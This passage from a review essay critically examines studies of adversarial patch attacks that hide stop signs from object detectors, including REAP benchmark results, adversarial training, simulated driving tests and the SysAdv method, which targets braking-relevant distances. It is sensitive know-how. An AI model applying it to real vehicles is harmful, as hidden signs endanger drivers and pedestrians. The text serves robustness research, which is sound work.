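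The 2022 version of the paper tested RP2 patches on YOLOv5. A single 10 by 20 inch rectangle, close in size to the early stickers, succeeded on 37.9% of real stop signs. The smallest patch succeeded on 17.8% of real stop signs and 14.9% of synthetic ones, a rare case in which the synthetic test did not overstate success. Over all 11 classes, the ASR was 44.4% for the smallest patch, 58.7% for one rectangle and 85.0% for two, so YOLOv5 offered no clear protection compared with the other detectors. The 37.9% for stop signs is well below the 63.5% that Eykholt and colleagues measured outdoors on YOLOv2, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to show that YOLOv5 is more robust.

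The team argues that large patches are less of a threat because people would notice them. But noticing a patch protects only the cars that pass after someone removes it. Eykholt and colleagues never claimed that their stickers were invisible.

### How strong the attacks were

Hingun and colleagues ran several checks to see whether their attacks were simply too weak.

The REAP team compared RP2 and DPatch, each with two optimisers (PGD and Adam), which are rules for turning the calculated gradients into changes to the pattern. The mean ASR of the four combinations ranged from 37.9% to 41.2% on Faster R-CNN and from 28.0% to 31.6% on DINO. On YOLOF it ranged from 38.9% for DPatch with PGD to 48.0% for RP2 with Adam. The team saw no significant difference and used DPatch with PGD for the main tables because it worked consistently against detectors with a defence. For undefended YOLOF and DINO,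 the main tables therefore show the lowest of the four results.

They also added random colour changes and noise while computing the patch, hoping the pattern would carry over better to new photographs. On REAP, Faster R-CNN's miss rate stayed between 15.4% and 16.1% at every strength they tried.

Another test gave the attacker a separate patch for each sign in each photograph and exact knowledge of how it would appear there. No real attacker can predict a camera frame this precisely, so the team treats the result as an upper limit for all other attacks. In the 2022 version, these patches raised the average ASR across classes on undefended Faster R-CNN from 24.7% to 35.2%, and the ASR on stop signs from 2.5% to 5.0%.

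The 2023 results exceeded this limit. An ordinary DPatch pattern, with one patch for the whole class, reached 39.2% on Faster R-CNN overall and 27.7% on stop signs. The stop sign figure is more than five times the 5% maximum that the 2022 results suggested for small patches on the same photographs. Between the two versions, the team had replaced its version of the ShapeShifter attack with DPatch and changed the relighting percentiles, and the detector's own miss rate had risen from 16.2% to 20.2%, so the attack may not account for the whole increase. The separate patches also had fewer optimisation steps (200 in 2022 and 100 in 2023, against 1,000 for the ordinary ones) because they needed about a week of computing time, so the program may have stopped short of the best pattern even with perfect knowledge of the scene.

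An attacker who has chosen one particular stop sign falls between these two cases. They could photograph the sign from many positions and at different times of day, then compute a patch for that sign alone. Such a patch would probably work better than one computed for a whole class from 5 or 50 photographs. Hingun and colleagues concede that more photographs might help the attacker and say they set the limit to keep enough signs for the test.

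The REAP paper's claim that patches are a smaller threat than previously believed is well supported for small, general-purpose stickers, but much less so for large stickers. The benchmark does not really test an attack tailored to one sign.

### Adversarial training

The team also tested adversarial training as a defence. This method computes new patches during training and places them on the signs, so that the detector learns to find the signs despite the patches. The team computed each sign's patch in five steps and chose its location at random so that the detector would not get used to one position. The table gives the results for the three detectors after this training.

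| Patch (inches) | Measure | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | REAP, miss rate | 3.1% | 21.0% | 9.4% |
| 10 × 10 | REAP, miss rate | 3.8% | 22.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 × 20 | REAP, miss rate | 6.1% | 27.1% | 1.2% |
| Two of 10 × 20 | REAP, miss rate | 13.9% | 57.7% | 3.6% |
| 10 × 10 | REAP-S, ASR | 5.1% | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 × 20 | REAP-S, ASR | 23.5% | 34.7% | 0.1% |
| Two of 10 × 20 | REAP-S, ASR | 53.6% | 64.3% | 4.3% |

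With adversarial training, small patches almost stopped working, and Hingun and colleagues suggest that this training may be enough to protect against patch attacks in the real world. But two large rectangular patches still defeated the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF on more than half of the signs in REAP-S.

The defence seems to do little harm to accuracy on unpatched images. The team reports a loss of about 5 points of mAP, but in the REAP table mAP rose from 72.9 to 73.3 on Faster R-CNN, from 54.8 to 55.0 on YOLOF and from 68.2 to 74.2 on DINO. The 5-point loss may refer to REAP-S.

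After adversarial training, DINO oddly missed fewer signs with a patch than without one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfit to the patches seen in training, and they also note on their conference poster that adversarial training seems to overfit to the attack. If the training patches appeared only on signs, DINO may have learned to treat a patch as evidence that a sign is present. Its near-zero ASR would then partly reflect this association, which a different kind of pattern might not trigger.

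A low ASR after adversarial training can also be misleading. Training sometimes distorts a model's gradients so that the attacker's program no longer finds effective patterns, even though they still exist. This is called gradient obfuscation. One test for it is to try patches computed on other models, which should do worse than a working white-box attack. In most cases they did. On the defended Faster R-CNN, however, patches from the defended YOLOF reached 7.0%, against 5.1% for patches computed on Faster R-CNN itself. On the defended DINO, patches computed on synthetic signs reached 0.4%, against 0.1%. The team sees no sign of obfuscation, but these small differences suggest that the white-box attack had not found the best available pattern.

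Separate patches for each sign raised the ASR to 16.0% on the defended Faster R-CNN, 28.2% on YOLOF and 2.7% on DINO. A patch large enough to cover any sign completely defeated the undefended detectors and the defended Faster R-CNN and YOLOF on over 99% of signs in REAP-S, but the defended DINO on only 66%. Since the 11 classes are defined by shape, DINO could apparently still classify many covered signs by their outline. On REAP, where shape alone does not identify the sign, the ASR against the defended DINO rose to 78%.

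Hingun and colleagues call their conclusion about the defended detectors tentative and ask for further research. Their evidence comes from two attack methods and one defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers 13 patch attacks, 11 defences and 11 detectors, with a dataset of 94,000 images containing 94 types of patch.

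## 2023: reproduced stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

A driving system combines detections over time rather than acting on single frames, and it only has to recognise a stop sign early enough to brake. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested whether reproduced RP2, SIB and FTE attacks could make a simulated car overrun a stop sign. None did, although the most effective one had an average success rate of 71.2% on single frames. The paper also presents a modified attack that makes the car cross the stop line in most runs.

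### Filming the signs from the roadside

For each of four detectors, Wang and colleagues picked the published attack they considered most effective: RP2 for YOLOv2, SIB for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and FTE for YOLOv5. They also ran FTE on YOLOv3. They computed the RP2 and FTE attacks anew with rebuilt code, but for SIB they reused images from its authors. They printed each sign at full size on several large sheets joined together.

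To check their version of RP2, the researchers repeated the original outdoor test, which starts at 30 feet (9 metres). The attack succeeded in 61.0% of frames, close to the original 63.5%.

They then filmed all the signs from the path of a passing car, instead of moving straight towards them as earlier teams had done. They filmed with a phone on sunny days and collected at least 400 frames in each of nine distance ranges, one from 4 to 5 metres and eight 5-metre ranges covering 5 to 45 metres.

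RP2 did much worse in this footage. YOLOv2 missed the patched sign in 41.8% of frames between 4 and 5 metres and in 10.0% between 5 and 10 metres. The footage stops at 4 metres, whereas the original test went closer. But even if YOLOv2 had missed the sign in every closer frame, a steady approach from 9 metres would give a success rate of about 53%, still below 61.0%. The roadside view or another difference between the recordings, such as the light, probably explains part of the drop.

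SIB's success rate fell even more. Its originally reported average was 70% against YOLOv3 at 10 to 15 metres, but in the new footage YOLOv3 detected the SIB sign in every frame at that distance. The pattern came from the original SIB files, so the difference must be due to the detector's weights, the print, the camera or the scene.

### Misses that the patch did not cause

The table shows how often each detector found the sign, in percent of frames, by distance in metres.

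| Distance | YOLOv2, plain | YOLOv2, RP2 | YOLOv3, plain | YOLOv3, SIB | YOLOv3, FTE | YOLOv5, plain | YOLOv5, FTE | Faster R-CNN, plain | Faster R-CNN, SIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 100 | 58.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 89.9 | 100 | 91.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 5–10 | 100 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10–15 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15–20 | 31.3 | 34.6 | 100 | 90.4 | 87.3 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
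| 20–25 | 0 | 0.1 | 80.1 | 38.2 | 42.9 | 98.7 | 88.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 25–30 | 0 | 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 30–35 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 52.3 | 3.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 35–40 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40–45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 53.2 |

The paper's overall ASR does not subtract the misses on the plain sign, but readers can do so using the table. For YOLOv2, the nine detection rates average 33.6% for the plain sign and 28.8% for the RP2 sign. These correspond to the average miss rates in the first section, 66.4% and 71.2%, so the patch adds 4.8 percentage points.

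Nearly all of this (4.6 points) comes from the 4–5 metre range, which covers one metre of road but counts as much as each 5-metre range. With the ranges weighted by length, YOLOv2 misses the plain sign 72.9% of the time and the patched one 74.1%, a difference of only 1.2 points.

The next table applies the same correction to all five attacks, with the nine ranges weighted equally as in the paper. Only the overall ASR was published, and the other columns are calculated from the detection rates above. The last column uses the formula from the first section, which counts only detections that the patch could have removed.

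| Attack and detector | Overall ASR | Plain sign missed | Added by the patch | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 points | 14% |
| SIB on YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 points | 15% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 points | 16% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 14.9 points | 20% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 points | 5% |

The overall ASR falls with each newer YOLO version because the detection range grows, while the corrected ASR rises slightly. The lower overall ASR is therefore not evidence that newer versions are more robust. YOLOv2 detected the plain sign in most frames up to 15 metres, YOLOv3 up to 25 and YOLOv5 up to 35. A longer range lowers the overall ASR even when the patch is equally effective. If FTE had removed the same share of detections on YOLOv5 as on YOLOv3, its overall ASR would have fallen from 53.3% to about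 38%, slightly below the measured 41.0%.

At some distances, YOLOv5 was harder to attack than YOLOv3. Between 20 and 25 metres, FTE removed almost half of YOLOv3's detections but only about a tenth of YOLOv5's. On both detectors, the patch had most of its effect near the limit of the detection range, where the detector already had trouble with the plain sign, and that limit is further away for YOLOv5. The detection rate itself matters most to a driver, and averaged over the whole stretch, YOLOv5 still found the patched sign more often than YOLOv3 found the plain one (59.0% of frames against 55.5%). The patches also differ, since the team computed FTE separately for each detector.

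Faster R-CNN is the only detector whose low ASR is not due to the correction. But the attack was replayed against a copy of the model that may have had different weights, so the 5.2% ASR is weak evidence of robustness.

### Why the simulated car stopped

Wang and colleagues ran the driving test in SVL, a simulator for autonomous vehicles, on a map of San Francisco at noon on a sunny day. A program replaced the detectors. It took the stop sign's position from the simulator and either passed it on as a detection or randomly dropped it, with the probability of dropping it set to the miss rate measured on film at that distance. A tracker linked the remaining detections over time, a planner from Baidu Apollo (a full driving system) decided when to brake, and standard controllers operated the brakes and steering. The team ran each setting ten times from random starting positions at 25, 30 and 35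 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

The result depends heavily on the braking distance. A car at speed $v$ with constant deceleration $a$ needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 6 m/s², the hardest braking in the study, this is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. The driving system has to know about the sign before the car gets that close. A first detection at 8 metres comes too late at all three speeds.

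The tracker makes it difficult to hide a sign the system has already detected. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one that developed FTE, describe the usual design in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. A Kalman filter predicts where each known object should appear in the next frame, and the tracker matches new detections to these predictions. The tracker creates a track, its record of one object, only after $H$ frames with a detection, so that a brief false alarm has no effect. It deletes the track only after $R$ frames in a row without a match. A common recommendation is 0.2 seconds for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, or 4 and 40 frames at 20 frames per second. A car at 30 mph travels 0.67 metres per frame, so after detecting a sign over less than 3 metres of road, the system keeps its track for the next 27 metres without another detection.

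At 30 frames per second, an attacker must hide an object in 60 consecutive frames to delete its track. Yunhan Jia and colleagues conclude that even a 98% success rate per frame is not enough, because a single detection restarts the count. If each frame's outcome were independent, a patch with that success rate would hide the object throughout a given series of 60 frames only about 30% of the time.

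An earlier simulation had shown this effect with stop signs. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in autonomous driving, noted that no stop-sign study had tested a whole driving system. They ran RP2, SIB and ShapeShifter at 10 to 30 mph in three lighting and three weather conditions. Their RP2 reproduction reached 66.4% on single frames, again close to the original. They could not reproduce SIB's published strength, so they dropped detections at the published rates instead. RP2 and SIB caused no violations, and ShapeShifter caused them only at 10 mph.

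Shen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the tracker, which had usually registered the sign before the patch began to work. ShapeShifter succeeded at 10 mph because a car at that speed covers only 9 metres in the two seconds it takes to delete a track, and ShapeShifter hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres. The SIB result used the original success rates, so a weak reproduction cannot explain it. However, those rates only cover distances up to 25 metres, and the outcome depends on how often the simulated detector found the sign from further away.

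In the 2023 study, the patches mostly failed because the detector still found the sign at the distances where the car had to react, whatever the length of the tracker's memory. A car at 30 mph has to detect the sign by the time it is 15 metres away, and YOLOv3 found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. For RP2 at 25 mph, the decisive frames are those just beyond 10 metres, where YOLOv2 found the patched sign slightly more often than the plain one. A system with a very short memory would have stopped in both cases. Wang and colleagues confirmed this for FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph by also testing trackers that delete a track after only 5 or 6 missed frames. With hard braking, the car still stopped in every run.

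With gentler braking, at 3.4 m/s², the original FTE caused violations in 20%, 50% and 40% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. The paper reports no runs with a plain sign under these conditions. By the formula above, the car would need 36 metres to stop, and YOLOv5 detected the plain sign in only 25.3% of frames between 35 and 40 metres. Some of these violations might therefore have happened without a patch, which would repeat the baseline problem in the driving test.

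The reported zero violation rate also covers fewer cases than it seems to. The main results show no violations for any detector at any of the three speeds, with or without a patch. But a later comparison leaves out RP2 at 30 and 35 mph and FTE on YOLOv3 at 35 mph, because Wang and colleagues included only cases in which the car never overran the plain sign. This implies that the car sometimes overran the plain sign in the omitted cases, which contradicts the main results. The later account is more plausible, since YOLOv2 never detected the plain sign beyond 20 metres and a car at 35 mph would therefore detect it too late to stop. That leaves only the 25 mph runs as usable evidence on RP2. Each setting was also run only ten times, and an attack with a true violation rate of 25% would have about a 1 in 18 chance of causing no violations in ten runs.

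### SysAdv

Wang and colleagues concluded that the old attacks concentrated on the wrong distances. Their improved version, SysAdv, keeps the loss function of RP2 or FTE and changes only the sizes at which the program pastes the sign into its training scenes.

The first change concerns how often each size appears. A sign of real width $L$ at distance $D$ has a width of $s = fL/D$ in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. As the car drives from 40 metres to 30, the sign grows by only a third, but from 15 metres to 5 it triples, although both stretches take the same time. Most frames therefore show a small sign. If the camera records $\eta$ frames per second and the car drives at speed $v$, the number of frames per unit of size is

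$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

SysAdv accordingly picks each size $s_i$ with probability

$$p(s_i) = \frac{1/s_i^2}{\sum_k 1/s_k^2}$$

Earlier attacks sampled sign sizes uniformly during training. For widths between 30 and 416 pixels, 82% of the sampled signs would be wider than 100 pixels, compared with about 25% under the new rule.

The second change restricts the range of sizes by limiting the distance to the sign. The minimum is the braking distance, because hiding the sign at closer distances hardly affects whether the car can stop in time. The maximum is the distance at which the detector just begins to find a plain sign. The team calls the distances between these limits the system-critical range.

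A simulated test of RP2 on YOLOv2 shows why this helps. A patch trained on the full size range of 30 to 416 pixels succeeded in 98.6% of frames between 4 and 5 metres but in at most 6.1% in each range between 5 and 20 metres. A patch trained only on 30 to 100 pixels succeeded in 6.7% of frames at the closest range, then in 37.1%, 68.3% and 81.1% in the next three. It seems that a single pattern cannot work well at every size, so an attacker gains by sacrificing success at close range.

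The team printed the new signs, filmed them the same way and repeated the simulation. The table shows the share of runs with a violation.

| Attack and speed | Original | New size weighting only | Restricted range only | Both (SysAdv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
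| FTE on YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The six results for SysAdv average 72%, which the paper reports as a gain of "around 70%". This gain is in percentage points, since the original attacks all scored zero. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph comes from a version with an extra term for smoother patterns; without that term, the violation rate was zero.

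These results show that the earlier zero doesn't prove a complete driving system is safe from patches. The simulated system and detectors were the same, but the old patterns were ineffective at the distances where the car decides to brake. YOLOv5, the most recent YOLO version in the study, failed in 8 of 10 runs at 30 mph and in all 10 at 35 mph.

The results also show that a higher overall ASR does not necessarily mean more traffic violations. RP2 had an ASR of 71.2% but caused no violations at 25 mph, whereas SysAdv on YOLOv5 had an ASR of 62.3% and caused a violation in every run at 35 mph. YOLOv5 missed the SysAdv sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. It detected the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 metres, but by then the car could no longer stop before the line.

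SysAdv was less effective against slower cars. At 25 mph, the car only needs to detect the sign from about 10 metres away, and YOLOv5 missed the standard SysAdv sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. With ShapeShifter, by contrast, only the slowest car failed. SysAdv prevents the tracker from registering the sign in time, which is easier at higher speeds because the car must react from farther away. ShapeShifter made the tracker drop a sign it had already registered, which requires many frames at close range.

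Changing the tracker's settings had little effect on SysAdv. Across three settings and two braking strengths on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, it caused violations in 90% to 100% of runs, compared with an average of 18% for the original FTE. Wang and colleagues did not compute a SysAdv patch for Faster R-CNN, so the study does not show whether that detector's long detection range would protect a car.

### Limits of the simulation

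Dropping detections at random probably made the original attacks look weaker than they were. With a miss rate of 90%, the chance of 40 independent misses in a row is only about 1.5%. Real misses tend to come in long stretches, because consecutive frames look almost the same and a pattern that fools the detector in one will often fool it in the next. A patch with the same average miss rate could therefore cause a track to be deleted far more often than the simulation suggests. The effect on SysAdv is likely smaller, because it hid the sign almost completely at the distances that mattered most.

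The detection range also depends on the camera. On the phone footage, YOLOv2 never detected a plain sign between 20 and 25 metres, but in the purely simulated test it detected a patched sign in 41.5% of frames at that distance. A car camera with a different lens or resolution would change the system-critical range and therefore the violation rates. All the footage was also shot on sunny days.

The study used one type of tracker, with varied settings. Some production cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it. Doing so would defeat an attack like ShapeShifter's but would not by itself help against a patch that delays the first detection.

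The violation rate also counts braking late the same as not braking at all. A car at 35 mph that starts to brake hard 15 metres before the line instead of 20 would cross it at about 18 mph and stop 5 metres beyond it. A car that never registers the sign would enter the junction at full speed.

*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the zero result for older attacks. The team altered the stop sign in CARLA, another driving simulator, with patterns inspired by early papers, including ShapeShifter. Their car drove at 85 km/h (53 mph) and braked with constant force as soon as the detector reported a stop sign. It stopped about 4 metres before the unaltered sign and about 10 metres beyond the altered one.

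At that speed, the difference corresponds to starting to brake only 0.6 seconds later. The car was also driving much faster than traffic usually does on roads with stop signs, and it did not adjust its braking force to the distance left. When Romano Martinez and colleagues let the car adjust its braking to its speed and distance, it stopped 7 metres before the altered sign. Their result shows that a short delay can matter for a fast car with a crude braking rule, but it is little evidence about the car that Wang and colleagues simulated.

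To use SysAdv, an attacker needs white-box access to the detector and a reasonable estimate of the car's braking distance and of how far away its camera can detect a sign. A 2022 poster by Wang, Luo and colleagues, *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, reported early results for RP2 and FTE and announced further tests on a research chassis the size of a real car. The 2023 paper reports only simulated driving, and it leaves open whether any of these attacks would work on a commercial system such as Tesla's.

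## 2024: old patch patterns shown to YOLOv5 and YOLOv8

YOLOv5 was the newest detector in the 2023 driving study by Wang and colleagues. Li, Dai and Xiong (2024) added YOLOv8 in *WIP: Adversarial Object-Evasion Attack Detection in Autonomous Driving Contexts*, a short work-in-progress paper for the VehicleSec symposium. They copied the RP2 and ShapeShifter patterns of 2018 onto a stop sign in the CARLA simulator and showed it to both detectors. The study is therefore a replay, with no newly computed patches. YOLOv8 detected both signs, but this is only weak evidence that newer YOLO versions are more robust.

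### One image per pattern

Li and colleagues extracted the patterns by hand from the earlier papers and changed the surface of CARLA's stop sign to match. They did the same with four patterns meant to hide pedestrians and cars. Both detectors were off-the-shelf "nano" models, the smallest in each version, with 1.9 million parameters for YOLOv5 and 3.2 million for YOLOv8.

In the first test, the team gave each detector still images of the altered objects and recorded its confidence in the true class. The RP2 sign scored 0 on YOLOv5 and 0.95 on YOLOv8, and the ShapeShifter sign scored 0.40 and 0.77. Over all twelve images of signs, pedestrians and cars, YOLOv5 averaged 0.08 and YOLOv8 averaged 0.63.

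The zeros probably stand for scores below 0.25. That is the lowest non-zero score in the results, which suggests that the program discarded every box below it. YOLOv5 may therefore have given the RP2 sign a score of about 0.2, which would still be far below 0.95. The team ran each image three times and averaged the scores, but a trained detector normally returns the same output for the same image, so this is effectively one measurement per sign and detector.

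A bigger problem is that the still-image results include no unmodified sign. YOLOv5 scored 0 on nine of the twelve images, including all six of cars. The patterns may have been very effective, or the smallest YOLOv5 model may have trouble with these rendered objects whatever is painted on them. Li and colleagues read YOLOv8's score of 0.77 on the ShapeShifter sign as a "non-negligible impact" of the attack, but in their driving test the scores for clean and altered signs averaged about 0.8 over much of the approach, so 0.77 may be close to what YOLOv8 gives an ordinary stop sign in CARLA.

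The team suggests that RP2 did better than ShapeShifter on YOLOv5 because RP2 was made for YOLOv2 and ShapeShifter for an R-CNN detector. That is plausible, but ShapeShifter did better on YOLOv8, which is also a YOLO model. With one image per pattern, I would not give much weight to either ranking.

### The driving test

For the second test, a simulated car approached the sign at 30 mph from 50 metres away, at noon on a sunny day in CARLA's small-town map. The team recorded a clean sign, an RP2 sign and a ShapeShifter sign at three places, with ten runs each, and fed the videos to both detectors. The approach takes under four seconds, or about 112 frames at the 30 frames per second they used.

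Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the clean one. Between 25 and 5 metres, confidence was mostly around 0.8. It dropped in the last 5 metres, which Li and colleagues attribute to the steep viewing angle and the camera's narrow view. Both detectors did better at the second location than at the other two. The paper shows these results as curves of confidence against distance and gives no success rates, so a small effect of the patches could be hard to spot.

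The ten runs at each place share the same speed, light and road, so they add less evidence than ten independent runs would. The real sample size is closer to three, the number of places. The number of videos is also unclear. The paper reports 180, but three kinds of object in three versions, at three places with ten runs each, would give 270.

Li and colleagues say that no attack had a high success rate once they considered system-level features. These features are two braking distances marked on the curves, 15 metres for the simulated car of Wang and colleagues and 36 metres for a human driver, including reaction time. In the test by Li and colleagues, the car kept a constant speed and never reacted to the sign, so the test measures detection in single frames along a realistic path, without a tracker or a decision to brake. At 36 metres YOLOv5 failed to detect the stop sign in time, but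 the curves for clean and altered signs were similar, so the failure was mostly due to the detector's limited range.

### Why YOLOv5 missed the sign in one test and found it in the other

The RP2 sign scored 0 on YOLOv5 as a still image, but the same model detected it reliably on the simulated road. Several differences between the tests could explain this, and the study does not separate their effects.

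The first is the sign's apparent size. The videos were 640 by 640 pixels, but the paper does not give the camera's field of view. At 90 degrees, CARLA's default, a 36-inch stop sign would be about 20 pixels wide at 15 metres and just under 60 at 5 metres. A sign 20 pixels wide still shows the red octagon but very little of a pattern. If the sign was much larger in the still image, YOLOv5 received far more of the pattern's detail there than during most of the drive.

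The surroundings may also have helped the detector recognize the sign, which in the videos stands on the right-hand side of the road at an intersection. A still image that mainly shows the sign would lack these cues. Zhao and colleagues' SIB patches had already worked better without the sign's pole.

Finally, a single image may not be representative. A detector may miss a sign from one exact view and find it when the camera moves slightly, and the drive averages over many views. Running YOLOv5 on a clean sign in the same still view, and then on the altered sign at several sizes with and without the street, would have distinguished these explanations with fairly little work.

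### Does this make YOLOv8 more robust?

The argument that YOLO has become harder to attack is roughly that RP2 and ShapeShifter hid stop signs from the detectors of 2018, but the same patterns do not hide a stop sign from YOLOv8. At least one of them does hide it from YOLOv5 in a still image.

This assumes that the sign in CARLA carried the patterns that originally worked. A pattern copied from a figure in a paper can lose detail and change colour, and the simulator then renders it with its own materials and lighting. It is also not quite certain which RP2 pattern the team used, because they cite both the paper that attacked sign classifiers and the one that attacked YOLOv2, and these contain different stickers. If they used the classifier version, the result would be even weaker evidence of progress in detectors, because Lu and colleagues had already found in 2017 that YOLO detected signs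 made to fool classifiers.

The argument also assumes that the old detectors would have failed in the same test. Li and colleagues did not run YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN in CARLA, so they did not check whether the copied patterns still worked on their original targets. There is good reason to doubt that RP2 would have worked in the driving test. In the roadside footage of Wang and colleagues, a recomputed RP2 patch had a large effect on YOLOv2 only between 4 and 5 metres. In CARLA, detection of all signs dropped at about that range, which would have masked such an effect. YOLOv2 might therefore have passed the driving test too, so the result cannot show that YOLOv8 is better.

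Even if the patterns were copied perfectly, an attack's failure on a different model is weak evidence that the model is robust. ShapeShifter already failed on most other detectors when it was new in 2018. Chen and colleagues computed it on a Faster R-CNN with an Inception-V2 backbone, and a version with a ResNet-101 backbone found the "person" sign in every indoor view. YOLOv8's 0.77 on a ShapeShifter sign is consistent with those earlier results.

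RP2 also lost most of its outdoor success when Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers on Faster R-CNN. That detector already existed when they made the stickers, so the drop was not due to the detector being newer than the attack.

Old patterns can also fail on the next version of YOLO. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) tested patches for hiding a car, computed on YOLOv2, against YOLOv3. Three variants succeeded in 13.8%, 10.5% and 11.7% of cases, although they still worked very well at some viewing angles. These low rates don't show that YOLOv3 is robust, because the SIB patches that Zhao and colleagues computed on YOLOv3 itself had hidden stop signs from it in more than half of the frames, even outdoors.

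Li and colleagues did not compute a patch for YOLOv8, which is the most important gap in their argument. They also left out FTE, the published sign attack that Jia and colleagues had computed on YOLOv5. They conclude that existing attacks "may not impact" automated driving. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2023, but only about the original attacks and not about SysAdv, the modified version in the same paper.

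In a thesis, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, Quaranta (2025) first put patches from the literature on images of drones and found that they had limited effect on new models. He then computed patterns with white-box access to YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10, and these reduced detection on all three. Testing only the old patches would therefore have made these detectors seem more robust than they were. However, part of the gain came from repeating the pattern across the drone's whole surface instead of using one isolated patch, not from recomputing it. The results on drones also may not carry over to traffic signs.

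The last assumption is that two nano models can represent two generations of YOLO. The YOLOv8 model has about 1.7 times as many parameters as the YOLOv5 model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the newer design from the effect of size. The study did not test larger models of either version, which might behave differently.

Better evidence that newer versions resist transferred patches comes from a study of patches that hide people. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) evaluated 280 patches on 28 models and found YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 the most robust. But patches made with the larger versions of these two also transferred best to other models, so the newer detectors were also better surrogates for an attacker. Patches made with small models generally transferred less well. These results don't show whether a nano model is easier to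 attack than a large one, but they are a reason to control for model size when comparing versions.

I think the replay supports only the claim that someone who prints a stop-sign pattern from a 2018 paper probably won't hide the sign from YOLOv8. This is useful because copying a picture takes much less skill than computing a patch. The replay provides almost no evidence about an attacker who is willing to run the method again.

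### The explanation from training and context

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for YOLOv8's better scores. The first is that its revised box prediction method and modified loss function improve accuracy in general. The second is mosaic augmentation, a training technique that joins several photographs into one image. They suggest that this teaches YOLOv8 more about context, so it might recognise a stop sign despite the pattern because the sign is at an intersection.

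They present both as possibilities but did not test either. Testing them would require training the same model with and without mosaic, or moving the sign to a place where no stop sign belongs. YOLOv5's standard training also uses mosaic, so mosaic alone cannot explain a difference between the two versions.

The context explanation also fits the results poorly. If YOLOv8 made better use of a sign's surroundings, its advantage should be greatest on the road, where there are surroundings to use. Instead, the large gap between the models appeared in the still images, and on the road both models treated altered signs much like clean ones. Context could explain why YOLOv5 recovered in the driving test, but that would mean YOLOv5 uses it too.

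Training may still matter. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) found YOLOv7 slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8 to patches placed near traffic lights, and likewise attributes the difference to YOLOv8's better augmentation and stronger regularisation (measures that keep a model from fitting its training images too closely). But the two models differ in many other ways, so a slight difference between the finished models cannot show that training caused it.

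### A replay that worked on YOLO11

Few studies seem to have tested published patterns on YOLO versions after YOLOv8, but in one that did, the old pattern worked. Constant and Boonthum-Denecke (2026), in *Adversarial patch applied to the safety and security of autonomous vehicles*, printed a patch from a 2017 Google paper, which was made for image classifiers and not for traffic signs, and photographed it outdoors with a phone. They trained a YOLO11 model on public road datasets and compared its confidence with and without the patch. With the patch, the model's confidence fell from 0.54 to 0 for a stop sign and from 0.92 to 0 for a car. It also reported a truck where the stop sign was, with a confidence of 0.50.

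This appears to contradict the idea that old patterns no longer work on newer YOLO versions. The paper concludes that an almost eight-year-old patch can still fool a modern model. But the results cover only four scenes, and the model was not very good even without the patch. It gave the clean stop sign a score of only 0.54, and in the scene with a person it did not detect the person. There was also no control with a plain sheet of paper of the same size. Covering part of a sign that the model barely recognises could be enough to prevent detection, whatever is printed on the sheet.

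The model also detected a truck in the patched photographs of the car and the person, with scores of 0.26 and 0.27. Plain paper would not obviously explain the truck detections, so the pattern may push this model towards that label. Comparing the printed patch with a blank sheet in the same position, in a few more photographs, would show whether it does.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used RP2 to compute two printed bars for a real 35 mph speed limit sign and photographed it from 0.76 to 4.58 metres away. Four ordinary sign classifiers, two of them transformers, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. When trained with the paper's own method, the same four designs read it correctly in 12 of 16. The bars were computed on fixed models rather than the networks under test, so the paper describes this as a transfer setting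 and leaves attacks with direct access to the network for future work.

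## 2024–2025: reproduced attacks on production cars and newer detectors

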